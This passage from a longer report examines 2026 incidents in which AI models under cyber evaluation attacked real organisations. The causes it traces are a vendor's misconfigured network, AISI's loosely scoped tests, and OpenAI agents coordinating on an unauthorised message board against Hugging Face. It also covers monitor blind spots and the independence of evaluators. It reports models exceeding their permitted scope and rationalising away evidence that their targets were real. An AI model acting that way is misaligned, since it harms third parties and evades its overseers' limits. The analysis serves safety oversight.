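| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations |
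| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident with OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| By 19 September | Google confirms its incidents |

Irregular's tests therefore had an open connection at least some of the time from January onwards, and neither Irregular nor the four developers noticed for about six months. Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations in July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

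Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic (OpenAI, 2026). Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, Globes reported. According to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Meta's spokesman confirmed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let the model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and exploit a weakness in another company's service.

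The public had to wait longer for the full list. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that the company had declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Google had also been affected, and Irregular presumably knew this when it declined to answer, because Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, later reported Irregular's confirmation that it had told the relevant developers in late July. A vendor may owe its customers confidentiality, and Irregular wrote on 14 August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing, but Google did not confirm its incidents until about five weeks later.

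Irregular seems to have warned its direct customers, much as aircraft suppliers are expected to report faulty parts they have already released. Other buyers of AI tests and the public received no warning through any comparable process.

### The checks that nobody made

Anthropic and Irregular have each listed things they could have done differently. Some would have prevented the incidents, and others could only have ended them sooner.

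| Check | Who could have made it | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Test every route to the internet before the evaluation | Either firm | Found the open connection before a model used it |
| Write down and agree on the set-up of each exercise | Both firms together | Exposed the conflict between the prompt and the network |
| Search again for the fictional name before each run | Irregular | Given another chance to find the real website |
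| State in the prompt which systems were in scope | Either firm | Probably kept some models away from real systems |
| Monitor the logs during the run | Either firm | Allowed someone to stop an attack under way |
| Read transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards | Either firm | Found the January incident before the later ones |

Short deadlines made some of these checks harder. Irregular wrote that a typical job takes about 48 to 72 hours, and that testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations. Even 2,000 simulations in 72 hours is about 28 an hour, too many for a small company's staff to read. Irregular did not say who sets these deadlines, though developers presumably want the results before a planned release. But the deadline is a weak excuse for not testing the connection, which would have taken minutes.

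Irregular also argued that monitoring these logs is difficult. The models are supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software flags almost everything they do, including what the exercise requires. The attacks on real systems also came late, often after hundreds of steps. The argument is fair for software that tries to judge whether an attack is legitimate, but less convincing for a network that should have been sealed, because software can detect traffic leaving the network without making that judgment. There was also time to act on a warning. Anthropic later reported that each of its affected runs had lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

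Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival testing firm Gray Swan, was more forgiving and suggested that existing best practices might no longer be good enough. For this fault, Mittelsteadt seems right, because the models did not have to defeat any barrier. Axios corrected its article, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make clear that there had been no "escape".

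### Why reading a sample of the logs was not enough

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations while they ran, but usually it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's figures suggest that a sample could easily miss a problem this rare.

In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it broke into real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose a reviewer had picked n of those transcripts at random and would always recognise an attack on a real system. The chance of missing all six is roughly:

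(1 − n ÷ 141,006)⁶

n has to be about 55,000 for this to fall to 5%. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need more than four years of full-time work, and ten minutes is optimistic for a run that lasted ten hours or more.

Finding one of the six runs would also not have revealed the other victims. Four of the runs hit the same organisation, and the other two each hit a different one. The reviewer would have had to read nearly everything to have a 95% chance of finding all three incidents.

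| Transcripts read | Chance of finding at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 137,500 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Anthropic's automated search found the three incidents within about a day, so checking every transcript with software was practical once somebody decided to do it. But by then the models had already broken into the real systems.

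The search also missed the January incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the runs that might have had internet access, and they overlooked a set of transcripts that included it. Anthropic found the incident in August, while collecting files for an outside investigation. A random sample of the 141,006 runs could not have found it, because it was not among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

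Testing the network beforehand takes much less effort. A short program inside the test environment tries to contact an outside server, and if it gets an answer, the environment is not sealed. The program will find a fully open connection on the first attempt, without waiting for a model to do something that happens once in 23,500 runs.

A check that tries only a few ordinary websites can still miss a partly open network. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a separate case at the testing firm Frontier Security, whose network blocked most of the web but allowed access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the answers to its test there. Testers therefore have to try every route out of the network and repeat the check whenever the configuration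 changes.

### One scenario or several

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular wrote that the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that its customers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic had reported that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Only one involved the company name that matched a real website.

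The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the fault was in one scenario, Irregular could disable it and be reasonably sure its other tests were safe. If several scenarios shared the open connection, the fault was in how Irregular set up its networks, and every customer would need to know which of its runs had used those scenarios.

Anthropic's version seems more likely. Anthropic described each incident separately and counted the runs, whereas Irregular's post concentrates on the scenario with the matching name. Irregular also wrote in that post that most of the issues it had found came from controls on internet access, which is hard to reconcile with a fault confined to one scenario. Both firms may still be right that there was a single underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’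 in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident".

Irregular published the post on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Woodward complained more broadly to The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular used words such as "a handful" instead of giving the number of incidents or their dates. It did not name anyone responsible for the corrections or explain how an outsider could tell whether the corrections had worked.

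Irregular also gave three explanations for the matching name. It blamed human oversight, wrote that the real website was not widely known, and listed among its lessons that someone can register a new website after the engineers have chosen a name. Woodward observed that these imply different kinds of failure. Checking the name again before each run, which Irregular now plans to do, mainly helps if the website is new. If the first search was careless, the same search may miss the website again.

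Some of the criticism was unfair. The Record reported that Irregular had not stated whether it had notified the affected third parties, but the published post mentions notifying them. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before it started selling tests. That is reasonable in principle, though its customers could have asked about monitoring before they bought the tests.

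OpenAI relied on Irregular for the test, and also based its account of what happened at the affected website on Irregular's investigation. The owner of the Hyatt Regency similarly relied on the original engineers to recheck their own work. OpenAI could hardly avoid relying on Irregular in the first week, because Irregular ran the environment. Anthropic was less dependent on Irregular because it had searched the transcripts itself.

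### The supplier's fault and the models' behaviour

Constantin argued that the incidents were about supplier management, since they came from one misconfigured test environment, and that they would have been about what AI can do if four developers had separately lost control of their models. In July Anthropic similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as their developer intends). Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, which seemed understandable because the prompt ruled out internet access.

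By September Anthropic had partly changed its mind. Its researchers had read the transcripts more closely and rerun the models from various points in them, sometimes changing the evidence the model could see. They named two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that the internet was real, and recklessness, in which it kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

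The three models in the original report behaved differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When the researchers made the evidence stronger, the model generally carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise included it.
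- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. This may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because a model may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

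The revised account is more credible than the July one because it rests on more work and is less flattering to Anthropic. Irregular still maintained that the incident with the matching name showed nothing notable about any model's behaviour, because most leading models could easily have broken into the website. But the ease of the break-in does not explain why some models continued after seeing signs that the website was real.

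Both explanations can be true. A sealed network would have prevented the incidents however badly the models behaved, and more careful models might have done no harm even on an open one. The developers are responsible for both the network and the models' behavior, since they chose the vendor and trained the models. The network was easier to get right because engineers can test whether a connection is open, whereas Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how serious the models' faults were.

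Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated. This is a shared error, a mistake that two checks both miss because they rest on the same assumption. A monitor that checked where the traffic was going would not have depended on what the model wrote.

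### The UK institute's deliberate connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same weeks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluators in this case knew that the models could reach the internet. AISI ran two cyber exercises 122 times with seven models and let the models use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would.

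In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval, including attempts to deceive them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

| | Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the evaluators told the models | That they had no internet access | Which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet |
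| Runs affected | 6 of 141,006 in the first review | 10 of 122 |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, after months | AISI's security staff, within about three days |

The rates in the table are not a fair comparison of the models, because Anthropic's total covers many different exercises and AISI's covers one difficult task. They do show that sampling can find a problem when it is common. A reviewer who read 31 of AISI's transcripts at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run. AISI tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs, which included nine of the ten affected ones.

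Irregular's network failed verification because it did not match the description in Anthropic's prompt. Testing the connection beforehand would not have helped AISI, because its network matched its plan and the plan was inadequate. According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, AISI's prompt identified the simulated networks the models could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds, but it did not explain what the models were allowed to do on the internet. AISI wrote that it had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough.

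In some runs, mistakes in AISI's prompt also led the model to conclude that it could not finish the task without going out of scope. Something similar may have happened in Irregular's tests, where two of Anthropic's models turned to the internet after failing to reach the simulated target. An unsolvable exercise seems to push a persistent model to look outside it. But AISI's models also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so this explains only part of what happened there.

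AISI caught the problem sooner because its security staff were watching for unusual data leaving its systems. They saw some on 28 July and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. They were monitoring AISI's systems in general, and a program designed to supervise the exercise might have caught the first actions on 25 July.

AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and prepared to resume most of its work at the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them.

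### New requirements for evaluation vendors

Irregular responded by cutting off all internet access for the models it tests and planned to keep them offline until it had a new process for containing them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. This is sensible in the short term, but it makes some of the tests less realistic.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and set conditions for restarting them. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices. In general terms, the organisation should:

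- keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close supervision
- confirm that the exercise has a solution
- state in the prompt which systems and actions are in and out of scope
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of scope

Anthropic also wants vendors to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone has left the connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule, while "You do not have internet access" is false. A model that discovers the false statement may reasonably start to doubt what else is real.

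These practices address most of the checks that Anthropic and Irregular had missed, but their weakness is that the vendor does the verifying. Anthropic did not describe any inspection of its own or ask for a signed record before a run begins, so its assurance that the network is sealed resembles a supplier's certificate of conformance. The requirement would be stronger as a hold point, where the vendor could not start until a named person at Anthropic had reviewed the result of the connection test.

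OpenAI announced a review of how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards, and of how outside testers should report incidents. The Australian government's guidance of November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises them to test their emergency shutdown procedures. Giving the model a way to stop may matter too, because Anthropic reported that in the January incident the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

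SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that contracts let customers find out, months afterwards, whether their runs used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. The vendor would have to keep a record of each evaluation's configuration. Such records would probably settle whether Irregular's problem affected one scenario or several. The contracts between Irregular and its customers are not public, as ComplexDiscovery points out, so outsiders cannot tell which firm had agreed to check the network or who would pay for the damage.

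Irregular's August post promised a white paper on safer testing but gave no publication date. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four of its incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and interview Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. AISI also planned a review with METR. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic can give METR access to its own files, but METR may still need Irregular's cooperation to establish how the connection came to be open.

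## Who pays and supervises outside safety evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic also said long-term funding for such work "should come from pooled or government sources". The usual arrangement creates a conflict of interest because the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it, decides what it can see and for how long, and often has a say in what it publishes. An evaluator that reports something damaging may not be hired again, and one that wants the work may accept worse terms, as the reviewer of the Florida footbridge did when the designer was paying it.

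A developer can get a favourable report without asking for one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who runs the company Humane Intelligence, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Most outside evaluators test a model that the developer gives them. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic promises them access "comparable to an employee's" in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. This should let them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which they could not learn from the model alone.

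Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will red-team the models (try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. The agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can hire other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

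Accenture also has a large business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture could lose more than the evaluation work, because it would be criticising a product that its consultants recommend to clients. But those clients would be angry if Faculty missed a danger, and a firm of Accenture's size can probably afford to lose one contract.

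On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The three that AFP quotes are that an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have "other significant commercial business" with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, rules out evaluators that hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. This test is looser, and a big consulting firm could pass it more easily.

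### Who decides what gets published

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

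Ten days later Anthropic gave much better terms to the non-profit METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

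Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and do not need permission. METR was the only evaluator at the top level when the scheme began, so Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, was at a lower one. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. If that applies to Faculty, Anthropic would both pay for the evaluation and approve the report.

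METR's terms are better but still leave readers with little to check. In November it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. From the notice, readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. Trade secrets and safety evidence overlap heavily on this subject, so some redactions were probably unavoidable.

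### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The review of OpenAI's July incident shows how much influence a developer can have over an outside review even when it pays nothing. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, coordinating over several days on an unauthorised message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy. According to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, the scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies.

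Three researchers did the work. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, but they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

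OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted, as Reuters reported, that when drafting and redacting the report they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This is the clearest evidence in the episode of pressure on an evaluator, and the pressure came from needing future access to OpenAI and other developers rather than from money.

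The two non-profits were also running a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI computers never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

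| | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, with details still to be settled in September | Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, under the plan discussed in September | Six staff, with tools like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | No approval needed; METR can disclose and discuss redactions |
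| METR and Redwood on the July incident | No payment from OpenAI to METR | Six days, mostly on one week's events | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Not reported | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Broad summary only; they could not independently disclose redactions |

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and the research groups Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the agreements' terms at length.

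- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
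- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are worthwhile, but they do not give the assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI can often approve members of the evaluators' teams.

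Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an employee's warning. Apollo can ask to speak to employees who have not been approved in advance, but it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

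Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, but some employees may be reluctant to do so. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who know about the case have a reason to stay quiet.

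### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Under the normal system, each plant picks its auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

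1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A common fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also measured pollution at plants under the normal system, so the researchers could tell how often ordinary audits were false. Auditors reported that about 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

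Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. The drop in pollution matters more than the improved reporting, because audits are meant to change what plants do. The plants presumably polluted less because the regulator would now see their real emissions and could punish them.

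It is not clear how much of this would carry over to AI. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how well a common fund would work without the repeat measurements. Pollution readings are also easier to check, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no such limit for how likely a model is to deceive its developer, and two competent evaluators could honestly disagree. Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors, but only a handful of groups can do a deep assessment of a frontier model.

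The misconduct was also different, because the auditors in Gujarat invented numbers. None of the complaints about METR, Apollo or Accenture involves invented results, and the more realistic worry is that an evaluator will agree to a narrow scope or soften its wording. Repeating the evaluator's measurements would not reveal what it had left untested. Still, the experiment is good evidence against relying on professional pride to keep paid auditors honest, and it shows that changing how auditors are paid, chosen and checked can work quickly.

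### Should developers pay?

The best argument for letting developers pay is that nobody else is currently offering enough money. Anthropic justified paying Accenture by the "importance and urgency of this work", and a government fund could take years to set up. Developers also control the models, computers and staff that an evaluator needs, so they have to be closely involved whoever pays. A contract can set confidentiality rules, and a developer might refuse access without them. Unpaid work also tends to stay small, as METR's brief review of the July incident did.

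A developer can provide the money without choosing who receives it. If Anthropic put $1 billion into a common fund over five years, that alone would give the fund $200 million a year. Someone else could then pick the evaluators and decide whether to renew their contracts. METR's work at Anthropic also shows that an evaluator can get deep access without being on the developer's payroll. The main obstacles are finding someone acceptable to both developers and their critics to run the fund, and getting developers to let in evaluators they did not choose.

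Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers can face questions about its independence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The question is fair because the field is small and many people in it know each other. Disclosing those ties would help, as would using several evaluators with different backers.

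Direct payment by the developer seems acceptable as a temporary measure, but only if the evaluator can publish without approval and the developer cannot end the contract because of a bad finding. Those two conditions probably matter more at present than who pays, because even an unpaid evaluator is not very independent if it has to negotiate every redaction and depends on the developer to invite it back.

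### The rules so far

The main national commitment is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Reuters notes that the accord does not explain how the reviews should be done, and it has no means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. A developer can therefore choose a friendly evaluator, give it a narrow task and still claim to have kept the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

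States are going further, with Illinois due to require annual audits of AI developers from 2028 and California planning a registry of auditors. The federal government also issued guidance in October 2026, but guidance does not bind developers as a statute does. Legally required audits have a clear advantage over voluntary ones because the developer cannot stop them after a harsh report. But if the developer still picks and pays the auditor, the law leaves in place the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

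At present nobody routinely checks the evaluators' work. In the pilot at OpenAI, the company said it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outsiders cannot repeat most embedded evaluations because they have neither the model nor the unredacted evidence. A registry could help customers and regulators exclude an incompetent auditor, but somebody has to discover the incompetence first. The registry also has to be accurate, and the list that included the footbridge's reviewer was wrong.

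Researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October for an independent body that would set safety standards for the industry and keep a register of serious incidents. Such a body could also follow the example of the engineers in Gujarat by choosing a few evaluations at random each year, sending a second team with the same access to repeat part of the work, and publishing how often the two teams disagreed. Irregular's errors went unnoticed for so long partly because no one outside the contract had any reason to look for them.

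## What the failures share and which engineering controls suit AI vendors

In each of the failures so far, a check should have caught the error and at least one party could have stopped the work.

| Case | Error | Check that should have caught it | Why it did not | Who could have stopped the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City cables | Out-of-date limits in a test program | Comparing the program with the drawing | Nobody made sure the new limits had reached the program | The plant or Printed Circuits |
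| Hyatt walkways | A connection too weak for its load | The engineers' review of the shop drawings | A technician compared only sizes and materials | G.C.E., by withholding its stamp |
| Hubble mirror | A misplaced lens in the test instrument | Tests with two other instruments | Engineers trusted only the faulty one | Perkin-Elmer's managers or NASA |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Thruster data in the wrong units | An end-to-end test of the file | Apparently nobody ran one | JPL, by refusing an untested file |
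| Sapa's aluminium | False certificates for failed metal | Tensile tests | Staff changed the results | Sapa's managers |
| South Korean cables | Forged test reports | The reactor designer's review | The designer approved the reports | The utility or the regulator |
| Florida bridge | Too little steel across a joint | An independent design review | The reviewer left out the joints | The state, the university, the builder or the designer |
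| Boeing door plug | Four missing bolts | An inspection after closing the plug | Without a removal record, nobody sent an inspector | Boeing's production managers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests that reject correct repairs | Three expert reviews of each problem | Reviewers perhaps compared the tests only with the original repair | OpenAI, before publishing the set |
| Irregular's tests | A network open to the internet | A connection test before each run | Neither firm ran one | Irregular or the developer |

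In five of these cases, someone noticed that something was wrong or had changed: the technician at the Hyatt's engineering firm, the optical staff at Perkin-Elmer, JPL's navigators, a laboratory technician at Sapa and the inspectors in Florida. None of them could stop the work alone, and the people who could either did not hear about the problem or accepted a colleague's assurance. The firms therefore needed a rule that work stops until somebody has resolved the doubt, because more inspection alone would not have been enough.

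### Six causes and what answers them

The causes differ, and a control that deals with one can be useless against another.

- Nobody owned the task. The Hyatt's engineers and its steel fabricator each thought the other had designed the connection. A written list that puts one firm's name against each task, agreed before work starts, would have exposed the gap.
- Nobody verified an interface. This happened with the limits for the Kansas City cables, the units in the Mars file and the description of Irregular's network. The remedy is to send a known case through both sides and compare the answers, or, for a network, simply to try the connection.
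- The instrument was faulty. Perkin-Elmer's instrument approved a misshapen mirror, and a test set with a wrong answer key can similarly approve a wrong answer. Repeating the test does not help, so the buyer needs a measurement by a different method.
- Someone falsified the results. The buyer has to test samples that it picked itself, or get the original results directly from the laboratory.
- The check shared the author's assumptions. Anthropic's experimental monitor, for example, accepted a model's claim that the real internet was a simulation. A reviewer should start from the requirement or from outside evidence, before seeing the author's answer.
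- A record was missing. Boeing's inspectors had no reason to look at the plug. The record should be a condition of starting the work, because people who finish a job without one may never go back to write it.

The Florida bridge does not quite fit any of these. A separate firm reviewed the design using its own model, but it did not check the joints and certified the plans anyway. The best remedy in that case is a certificate that lists what the reviewer did not check.

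A paperwork audit might have found Boeing's missing record, but it could have missed the problem at Sapa, whose certificates looked complete. Retesting would have worked well at Sapa but would not have helped at Boeing, because nobody knew that a plug had been reopened and needed testing.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Firms often respond to a failure by adding a second check. The second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first.

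Suppose each check misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses are shared, perhaps because both reviewers use the same guidelines. Then 3% of all errors get past both checks for the shared reason. Each check misses another 7% for reasons of its own, and these coincide only by chance:

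errors that both checks miss = 0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 3.5%

Out of 1,000 errors, 35 get through instead of 10. A firm that assumed independence would underestimate its remaining errors by a factor of 3.5.

| Checks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One check that misses 10% | 10% |
| Two such checks, independent | 1% |
| Two such checks, with 30% of misses shared | 3.5% |
| Three such checks, with the same 30% shared by all | 3.0% |
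| One that misses 10% and an independent one that misses 30% | 3.0% |

A third check of the same kind adds very little, because it also misses the shared 3%. An independent check that misses three times as many errors does slightly better than a second good check with shared misses. Perkin-Elmer's engineers made the opposite judgement when they dismissed their less precise instruments.

A data vendor's second labeller often follows the same guidelines as the first and perhaps uses the same chatbot. A developer might do better to have its own staff run a smaller, rougher check, based on the purpose of the data instead of the vendor's instructions.

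The 30% is an assumption, but a buyer can estimate the real figure by planting known errors. If it plants 200 and each of two checks misses 20, about two errors should get past both checks if the checks are independent. If seven get past both, the checks share some weakness. The estimate is likely to be too low, because the buyer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

### Is outsourcing the cause?

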